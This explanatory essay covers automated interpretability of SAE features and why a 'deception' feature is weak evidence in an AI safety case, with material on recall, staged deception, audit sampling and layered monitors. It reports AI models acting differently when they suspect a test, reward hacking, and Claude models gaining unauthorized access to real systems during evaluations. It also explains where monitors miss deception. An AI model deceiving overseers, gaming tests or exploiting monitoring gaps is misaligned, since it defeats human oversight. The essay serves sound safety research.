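Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 the passages that most strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, with the activation written beside each token, and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A little over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

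Later pipelines apply the same idea to SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes scoring methods that need less compute. In one of them, a model called the scorer reads the explanation and sorts passages into activating and non-activating ones. The table shows where such a pipeline uses negatives.

| Step | What the model reads | Negatives |
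|---|---|---|
| Writing the explanation | Passages with the strongest activations | None, apart from inactive words in the same passages |
| Scoring the explanation | Activating and non-activating passages | Usually random passages, sometimes near misses |
| Testing with new text | The explanation, from which it writes examples | None |

A near miss is a passage that resembles the activating ones but doesn't activate the feature. A non-activating passage, near miss or not, is not a verified negative, because researchers don't know whether it contains the concept until the scorer reads it. The scorer's judgments serve as the concept labels for every passage in the test. Passages outside the test remain unlabeled, and these include almost all the text on which the feature is inactive.

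In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined some of the best-scoring explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits the explanation and on no other text. The explanations reached an F1 of only 0.56, which means that for every 100 texts that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, about 157 do only one of the two. When they intervened on the neurons, they also found little or no evidence that the neurons had the effects the explanations implied.

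Asking several explainers doesn't supply the missing negatives. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three explainers describe each of 16,384 SAE features and treated agreement as a sign of reliability. But explainers that read the same activating passages can all overlook the same exception. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases, so they add three scoring metrics and human review. The metrics are less likely to catch such exceptions if their non-activating passages are random.

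### Why random text makes a broad explanation look right

Neuronpedia, a public website with explanations of SAE features, described one feature as responding to web development instructions. When researchers generated text from that explanation, none of it activated the feature. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), the feature responds to code in the programming language Dart, a much narrower category.

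A test against random text would probably not have caught this mistake. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is about web development, one in 100 of those contains Dart code, and the feature is active on exactly the Dart passages. The scorer reads 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. If the non-activating passages are random, there is a 95 percent chance that none is about web development, and then the explanations "web development" and "Dart code" both get a perfect score. The table also shows the result of replacing 25 of the random passages with web development passages that contain no Dart.

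| Explanation | Accuracy, random negatives | Accuracy, half near misses | Precision on all text | Recall on all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dart code | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| web development | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With random negatives, the broad explanation scores almost perfectly even though the feature is inactive on 99 percent of the text that fits it. The top-and-random samples in the deletion tests had the same weakness when concepts were rare. Near misses reveal the problem, but the score of 0.75 isn't an estimate of accuracy on ordinary text. Web development makes up half of the non-activating passages in this test, compared with a thousandth of those in ordinary text.

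Random text is much better at revealing a wrong explanation when the wrong concept is common. In another example from *SAEExplainer*, the Neuronpedia explanation for a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles was "third-person singular verbs". Most reasonably long passages contain such a verb, so a scorer that applied the explanation literally would wrongly mark most of the random passages as activating.

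Features can also score high without being meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with baselines whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. On automated interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90. A score near 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that training found a real concept.

Broad explanations also make it hard to tell features apart. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one explanation can fit many features, so an adequate explanation doesn't identify a particular one. If one feature responds to Dart code, another to style sheets and a third to job advertisements for web developers, "web development" could score well for all three. Someone who used one of them to detect web development would miss most of it. Passages that activate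 one of the features but not the others would be useful near misses for finding more specific explanations.

Explanations written this way are now training data for other explainers. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to name a feature from its direction, without reading any activating text. The training targets were Neuronpedia explanations that a judge model had found specific and consistent with the activating examples. The checks included no near misses, so an overly broad explanation could still pass.

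The best version of the model produced explanations that agreed with Neuronpedia's on 52 to 81 percent of unseen features, depending on the test set. Meng and colleagues state that this measures agreement rather than correctness, and that their model may inherit errors from Neuronpedia's explanations. In some cases, the model's explanation seems better. For a feature whose strongest activation is always on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's explanation was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the model's was "forever".

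### How often a feature misses text like its own examples

The sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues measures misses without using an explanation. It counts how many new texts modeled on a feature's activating examples also activate the feature. For each feature, they searched 2 million tokens of text and took the ten strongest activations plus five others, chosen with a preference for stronger ones. They kept ten tokens on either side of each activating token and had GPT-4.1-mini write the new texts from these snippets.

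They had tried adding automated explanations to the prompt, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Based on the samples they looked at, they believe the explanations were sometimes too general. This is further evidence of overly broad explanations, from a test that doesn't depend on random negatives.

Ten texts per feature is a small sample, but chance can't explain the worst results. If all 1,347 features with high interpretability scores had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the texts were independent, we would expect about two features to score 0.5 or lower, but 82 did. With a true sensitivity of 0.8, we would expect about 44 to score 0.5 or lower and probably none to score 0.2 or lower, but 23 scored 0.2 or lower. The texts for each feature came from a single request and aren't fully independent, so the real noise is somewhat larger.

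Interpretability scores correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24). Some of the disagreement came from features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. Tian and colleagues examined these features and concluded that most were interpretable and the automated scores were wrong.

Wider SAEs, which have more features, also had lower sensitivity. In 29 SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. The share of misses roughly doubled, from about 7 to about 14 percent. The same trend appeared in seven designs of smaller SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to avoid some of the problems of scaling.

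Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages features with fewer than 15 activating examples and features that often stopped responding when the examples were shortened. This removed 51 percent of features at the smaller width and 79 percent at the larger one. If the excluded features are less sensitive, the true decline with width is steeper than the reported one.

Sensitivity can also be much higher than recall for the concept in the explanation. Suppose a feature responds only to requests about explosives, which make up a tenth of harmful requests, and the explainer labels the feature "harmful requests". The 15 examples are all about explosives, so the ten new texts probably are too. If the feature activates on nine of them, its sensitivity is 0.90, but its recall for harmful requests is about 0.09.

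### Absorption: when a narrower feature takes over

One cause of misses is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described in *A is for Absorption*. In one of their examples, a feature seems to detect words that start with S but is inactive on "short", because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. They could find such exceptions because a word's first letter is easy to check, so every word could be labeled.

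SAE training encourages absorption because it rewards using few active features. Suppose 1,000 passages are about mathematics, and 200 of those are about algebra. If one feature represents mathematics and another represents algebra, the algebra passages activate both, for a total of 1,200 activations. But if the algebra feature's direction also includes the mathematics component, the mathematics feature doesn't need to activate on algebra passages. The SAE can then reconstruct the text's activations equally well with only 1,000 feature activations.

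The mathematics feature now has a recall of 0.80, but its precision is still 1.00. Its strongest activations are on geometry and calculus, so an explainer given those examples has no evidence for writing "mathematics except algebra". Random non-activating text rarely includes algebra either. Even the sensitivity test could miss the gap, because new texts modeled on geometry and calculus may contain very little algebra.

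Near misses are a better way to find it. If someone searches for passages that resemble the geometry examples but don't activate the feature, many of the results should be about algebra. Checking which other features are active on those passages could then reveal the algebra feature, and a detector that used both features would recover the missing fifth.

The exceptions don't always form a recognizable category. Kim and colleagues describe "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide a concept arbitrarily, for example by splitting mathematical terms into two unrelated subsets. Each feature looks fine on its own, so the researchers have people compare the activating examples of similar features side by side.

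### Borderline activations in TopK autoencoders

A TopK SAE scores every feature on each input and keeps only the k highest, setting the rest to zero. A feature can therefore become inactive because another feature's score rose slightly. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. They trained SAEs of three widths on GPT-2, using three values of k. The table shows averages over the three widths.

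| k | Sensitivity of rare features | Inputs with a close cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

With k = 128, a rare feature that was active on the original text was inactive on the paraphrase about half the time. Common features were much more stable. Width made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589.

Allowing more active features makes them less reliable, because a larger k moves the cutoff down to where many scores are nearly equal. Suppose the four highest scores are 9.00, 7.00, 1.02 and 1.01, and a paraphrase changes each by up to 0.05. The same two features stay active with k = 2, but with k = 3 the third active feature can easily switch from the one scoring 1.02 to the one scoring 1.01. Reconstruction still improves with a larger k, so developers who look only at reconstruction error would not notice this problem.

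The explainer's prompt is also unlikely to show that rewording a passage can make an activation disappear. Rewording removed 94.1 percent of the activations closest to the cutoff, but only 0.6 percent of those farthest from it. The prompt contains a feature's strongest activations, which are usually far above the cutoff and therefore most likely to remain after rewording. Anyone who then counts every nonzero activation as a detection also counts the unreliable ones near the cutoff.

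Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training objective. If a feature is active on the original text, the objective keeps it ranked above its closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised rare-feature sensitivity by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction. Some of the remaining losses may be legitimate, since a feature that responds to a particular word should become inactive when a paraphrase replaces that word.

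These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with width and rose with the number of active features. The two teams studied different features. "Rare" in the GPT-2 experiments means active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, whereas Tian and colleagues included features with as few as 15 examples in 2 million tokens. The GPT-2 experiments also used SAEs with 3,072 to 12,288 features, while Tian and colleagues used SAEs with up to about a million. The type of SAE can't be the whole explanation, because Tian and colleagues' smaller SAEs included TopK ones with k fixed at 80, and sensitivity fell with width in those too.

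### A feature with complete labels

Precision and recall are far easier to measure when a simple rule can label every token. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied a feature that responds to Arabic script, in an SAE trained on a small one-layer language model. Arabic characters occupy known ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, so software can check all the text. The closed-world assumption holds here because any text the software doesn't flag contains no Arabic script.

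Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in the training data but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, about 620 times its base rate. This gives a precision of 0.81 across all activations, and precision was close to 1 for strong ones. The researchers could also look for Arabic tokens on which the feature was inactive, without first asking a model to write examples.

The labels required some care because the model's tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into fragments, some of which also occur in other scripts. The researchers estimated how strongly each piece of text indicated Arabic script, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the feature's activation.

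A range of character codes can identify Arabic script but not the Arabic language, because Persian and Urdu use versions of the same script. Most concepts that matter for safety can't be identified this way either. No range of character codes identifies a harmful request, so a passage without that label may be one that nobody has checked.

### Searching for near misses

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) find sentences similar to a feature's activating examples, then test whether the explanation wrongly predicts that these near misses will activate the feature. They report that this exposes biases in existing methods. They also improve explanations by dividing them into components and refining them step by step.

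The image experiments in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* suggest how much near misses can help. Each image that strongly activates a unit was paired with the most similar image that had below-average activation. A vision-language model received both sets, with instructions to name what was present only in the activating images. The model's 600 suggestions for 200 units included 390 different labels when it received only the activating images, and 529 when it received both sets. The labels from both sets also generally correlated better with the units' activations.

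The researchers also used the near misses when choosing among candidate labels. They represented each image as a list of numbers and subtracted what an activating image shared with its near miss. To test the chosen labels, they generated images from them and measured how strongly the images activated the unit, as a share of the unit's maximum activation. The table shows the averages for two sets of units, using candidate labels from an existing list.

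| Method | ResNet-50 | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Activating images only | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Near misses subtracted | 34.4% | 57.2% |

Including near misses changed one SAE feature's label from "spider" to "spider web". Almost all the activating images showed a spider, but the near misses showed insects and spiders without webs. The improvement was much smaller on real images, where the average correlation between the label and the unit's activation rose only from 23.3 to 24.2 percent. Another method that didn't use near misses reached 27.6 percent.

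Subtraction can also remove the concept itself. For a feature that responds to elephants, the near misses were other animals in similar surroundings. Subtracting what they shared removed "animal", and the label became "elephant tree", a plant. Halving the amount subtracted changed the label to "African elephant". On photos of skin lesions, where activating and near-miss images were extremely similar, full subtraction did worse than using no near misses when both methods chose from the basic diagnostic labels.

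These near misses were chosen because they don't activate the feature, but nobody has checked that they lack the concept. If an algebra passage doesn't activate the mathematics feature, the explanation "mathematics" may be too broad, or the feature may fail to detect some mathematics. Tian and colleagues avoided explanations because a test based on one can't easily separate a bad description from an unreliable feature. Whether the explanation or the feature is at fault, someone who wants to detect mathematics needs to know that the feature misses such passages.

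*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks explanations of image neurons by generating pictures of the proposed concept and measuring the activation rate, the share of pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of ordinary images do. For one neuron, the rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and only 0.26 for "small round beards", so the check can reject a wrong guess. But it uses no negatives, so an explanation that is too narrow can pass, as "dog" did for the pet unit in the earlier example with generated images.

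Ji and colleagues' explanations had an average activation rate of 86 percent, about 1.5 times the 58 percent of CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. Part of this gain comes from discarding explanations that score below the initial mean and averaging the rest, which raises the average even if no explanation improves. Without the verification step, the rate was 73 percent, about 1.3 times that of CLIP-Dissect. Discarding bad explanations is useful, but papers that do so should also report how many neurons are left without an explanation.

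A language model can also write near misses instead of searching for them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test features that supposedly represent reasoning in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. They insert tokens associated with a feature into other text and have a language model look for counterexamples. If adding a few words such as "therefore" to a recipe activates the feature, "reasoning" is probably the wrong name, even if all of the feature's strongest activations come from real arguments.

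## A safety argument that rests on a "deception" feature

Wrongly naming a feature "reasoning" mostly misleads researchers, but wrongly naming one "deception" could mislead the people who decide whether to deploy a model. They may set out their reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "this model will not sabotage our research", and breaks it into smaller claims that tests or other evidence can support. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote something close to a safety case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for the models that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had deployed by the summer of 2025. They judged the risk that a model's own misbehavior would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible.

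Suppose one of the smaller claims is that the model doesn't deceive its users, and the evidence is an SAE feature named "deception".

### Alarms and silence

Such a feature could support two different claims:

- When the feature is active, the model is deceiving someone. This depends on precision.
- While the feature is inactive, the model isn't deceiving anyone. This depends on recall.

The first claim is enough for staff deciding which transcripts (records of a model's sessions) to investigate. A safety case usually needs the second, because it has to argue that something bad is not happening. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Misalignment here means that a model has goals or habits its developers did not intend.

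The second claim can look better supported than it is when deception is rare. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, a feature that never activates has a recall of 0, yet 99.9 percent of the transcripts on which it is inactive are honest. The safety case should therefore report recall.

Missing labels affect the two claims differently. In an invented set of 10,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive. The feature is active on 60 of the deceptive transcripts and 40 honest ones, so its precision and recall are both 0.60. Reviewers have labeled 50 of the deceptive transcripts, mostly blatant cases, and the feature is active on 45 of these. Nobody has verified that any transcript is honest.

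A language model could fill in the labels. Suppose it marks as deceptive 55 of the 60 deceptive transcripts that activated the feature and 15 of the 40 that didn't. It also wrongly marks 20 honest transcripts as deceptive, 10 of which activated the feature.

| Treatment of unlabeled transcripts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (complete labels) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Counted as honest | 0.45 | 0.90 |
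| Left out | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Labeled by a language model | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| PU correction with the true labeling frequency | 0.90 | 0.90 |

All four treatments inflate recall, the score that matters most for the safety case. Counting unlabeled transcripts as honest also deflates precision, so the feature, which misses 40 percent of the deception, appears to catch nearly all of it and raise too many false alarms. If the reviewers had labeled a random half of the deceptive transcripts, recall would be about 0.60 in every row except the language model's.

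### Staged deception is not a random sample

Researchers often get their labels for deception from scenarios they set up, because models rarely produce clear examples unprompted. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal.

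Much deceptive behavior involves no intent to create a false belief. A stick insect fools predators without intending anything, and a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. To test whether the dog is reasoning about its owner's beliefs, Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the owner seems to believe. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly skeptical, it probably isn't. They apply the same thinking to a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may have learned a reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

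A model told to act as a dishonest character may also just be following instructions in a story, which makes it doubtful that its statements should be labeled deceptive. Smith and colleagues also found prompts that seemed to change what a model believed, so a statement contradicting its earlier answers could be sincere. If it is, a researcher who labels it a lie adds an honest statement to the positive examples of deception.

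Staged examples also violate the assumption behind PU corrections that labeled positives are selected at random. A role-played lie in a test is likely to be labeled because someone wrote the test to produce it, but a planned, unprompted lie in ordinary use has almost no chance of being labeled, so weighting can't help either. Recall could be overestimated if staged lies are blatant and easy to detect, or underestimated if they are reflexes or fiction, which a feature that responds only to strategic deception would miss.

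One way around the problem is to detect statements the model believes to be false, without trying to identify its motives. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports good results with probes for falsehood, trained on up to 152,980 examples. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after misbehavior began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did. It also flagged more than the agent did when monitoring itself or reporting on its own conduct. This is good evidence for using probes, but it doesn't establish how well they would detect kinds of deception missing from the tests.

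The choice of negatives also matters. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents under pressure, a probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. With its threshold set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8 percent of the deceptive sessions. At 1 percent, it detected only 18.9 percent. A probe can therefore rank examples almost perfectly and still miss most deception when false alarms must be rare.

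Neutral turns are probably also easier negatives than turns on which an agent was under pressure but stayed honest. If errors on different turns were independent, a 2 percent false alarm rate per turn would set off at least one alarm in about a third of honest sessions with 20 neutral turns.

The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it replayed sessions by Gemini, a different model. Its success shows that the activations of a model reading a session contain information about falsification in the text, but it is not direct evidence of what Gemini represented while acting.

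### An audit of one million transcripts

A developer can test both claims by reading a sample of real traffic. Suppose the feature flags 5,000 of 1,000,000 transcripts. Reviewers read 300 of the flagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find that 3 of them, or 1 percent, are deceptive. That suggests about 50 deceptive transcripts among the 5,000, although with so few finds, anything from about 10 to 145 is plausible. The first claim clearly fails, because about 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

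The reviewers also read a random 3,000 of the 995,000 unflagged transcripts and find no deception. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts is deceptive, the chance that n random ones include none is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate compatible with finding none, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

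n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 3,000, the bound is 0.001, or 0.1 percent. At any higher rate, the reviewers would have had more than a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case.

At a rate of 0.1 percent, the 995,000 unflagged transcripts could include up to about 995 deceptive ones, compared with about 50 among the flagged transcripts. Although the audit found no misses, recall could therefore be as low as 50/(50 + 995) = 0.048, or about 5 percent. The audit results are also consistent with a recall of 100 percent.

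Counting the unread transcripts as honest or leaving them out would hide this uncertainty and give a recall of 1.00, because all three known deceptions activated the feature. Weighting the sample up to the full million wouldn't help, because the sample turned up no deceptions and zero times any weight is still zero.

Staff looking for deception should still read the flagged transcripts first, because about 1 percent of them were deceptive, at least ten times the highest plausible rate for the others. But staff shouldn't assume the rest are free of deception.

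All of this assumes that reviewers recognize deception when they read it. If they overlook half of it, the bound on the unflagged rate doubles, and up to about 1,990 cases may be missing.

### Larger and better-chosen samples

The table shows what the developer could conclude from other samples of unflagged transcripts if reviewers again found no deception. It takes the 50 flagged deceptions as given.

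| Unflagged transcripts reviewed | Most that may be missed | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 at random | 995 | 5% |
| 10,000 at random | 299 | 14% |
| 30,000 at random | 100 | 33% |
| 60,000 at random | 50 | 50% |
| 2,000 suspicious and 1,000 others | 2,925 | 2% |
| 3,000 from the 200,000 that software could not clear | 200 | 20% |

Random sampling gets expensive quickly. Guaranteeing a recall of 90 percent means ruling out six or more misses, which would take around 390,000 reviews without a single find. (The rule of three gives a higher number, because it ignores the fact that such a sample is a large share of the whole.)

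Stratified sampling divides the transcripts into groups and samples each at its own rate. Suppose a second monitor marks 20,000 of the unflagged transcripts as suspicious. If reviewers read 2,000 of those and only 1,000 of the other 975,000, the miss rate in the larger group could be as high as 0.3 percent, which allows 2,925 misses. This is a weaker guarantee than a plain random sample of the same size would give.

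But the suspicious group is a much better place to look for a miss. If it contains 100 deceptive transcripts, reading 2,000 transcripts from the group should turn up about ten. A random 3,000 from all the unflagged transcripts would include none of the 100 about 74 percent of the time. A developer who wants to know whether the second claim is false should devote some of the reading to this group.

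To improve the guarantee without reading more transcripts, the developer needs outside evidence about the unflagged group. For example, 795,000 of the unflagged transcripts might contain only arithmetic that software has checked. Drawing all 3,000 reviews from the remaining 200,000 would then lower the maximum number of misses to 200. This works only if the software cleared the 795,000 correctly, so the developer should state that as a separate claim in the safety case.

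### How developers have used such evidence

Published risk reports seldom claim that a model is honest solely because a deception feature is inactive. Developers have more often used internal features and directions to explain bad behavior or to check whether a test can be trusted. For example, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during episodes in which the model acted recklessly. The finding helps explain these episodes, but they were known positives, so estimating precision would also require knowing how often the same features are active during harmless work.

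Another use concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0 percent on Anthropic's alignment tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. The original rate was not evidence that the model would behave well when it didn't suspect a test.

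Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. Weakening the directions for evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior, including cooperation with harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. This is mildly reassuring, but it would be much more so if we knew that the method exposes hidden deception when it exists. Anthropic acknowledges having no direct evidence that it does.

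The update also doesn't specify which inputs the experiment used as examples without evaluation awareness. If the model suspected a test in some of the supposedly ordinary conversations, those conversations were unchecked positives, like the striped shirts among the random photos. The resulting direction might then capture obvious tests better than subtle ones, and subtracting it would leave some awareness in place.

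Anthropic did measure recall for a separate system that monitors training. The monitor detected about 90 percent of the tested reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high training score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic already knew about these hacks and chose them for the test, so the figure isn't an estimate of the share of all reward hacks in training that the monitor would find.

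Outside reviewers have focused on the same weakness. In March 2026, the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity, or recall, of the alignment assessment. The assessment had missed some low-severity misbehavior, so METR thought it might have missed more. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

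Inferring safety from a lack of reported incidents is a closed-world argument, since it means assuming that a session without a report was safe. That assumption seems fair for major incidents, because someone would very likely notice them. It is much weaker for quiet deception, which users may never discover.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. One subclaim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given the alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

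Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reviewer can therefore accept a safety case's conclusion while rejecting the claim that a clean assessment means the model is safe.

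### One layer among several

Developers can reply that no serious safety case depends on one feature, and their documents largely support this. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic listed exploratory interpretability as one of at least six kinds of evidence that its model could not undermine the alignment assessment. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic guarded against misleading tests mainly by monitoring real use inside the company, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of a system, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

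How much this helps depends on how the layers connect. Suppose the audited feature has a true recall of 5 percent, a monitor that reads the text catches 60 percent of deceptive transcripts, and their misses are independent. If both examine every transcript, together they catch 1 − 0.95 × 0.40 = 62 percent, only two percentage points more than the text monitor alone. If the text monitor reads only the transcripts that the feature flags, the system catches 0.05 × 0.60 = 3 percent. Later layers can remove false alarms, but they can't catch deception in transcripts that never reach them.

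A large search by Anthropic had this second structure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during evaluations. Anthropic found three of them after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth among transcripts with internet access that the search had left out. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first stage flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

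Finding all four incidents again is weak evidence of high recall. Even if they were a random sample of such incidents, a search with only 47 percent recall would find all four 5 percent of the time. Random checks of the other 472 million transcripts wouldn't help much. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the search missed at most 100 incidents would take about 14 million reviews that turned up none.

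A model can hardly break into an outside system without leaving an address in the transcript, so a transcript in which the search finds no sign of internet access is close to a verified negative. Deception leaves no comparable mark that software can look for, so an inactive "deception" feature can't show with similar confidence that a transcript is free of deception.

OpenAI evaluates its layers on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of internal traffic. The incidents and attacks supply known positives. The audits could reveal unknown misses if they include traffic that no layer flagged. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure false-negative rates on open-ended real-world traffic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

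Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models increasingly solve problems without putting their reasoning into words. Monitors that read text may therefore catch less, which makes monitors of internal activations more urgent. Anthropic already runs some of these in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
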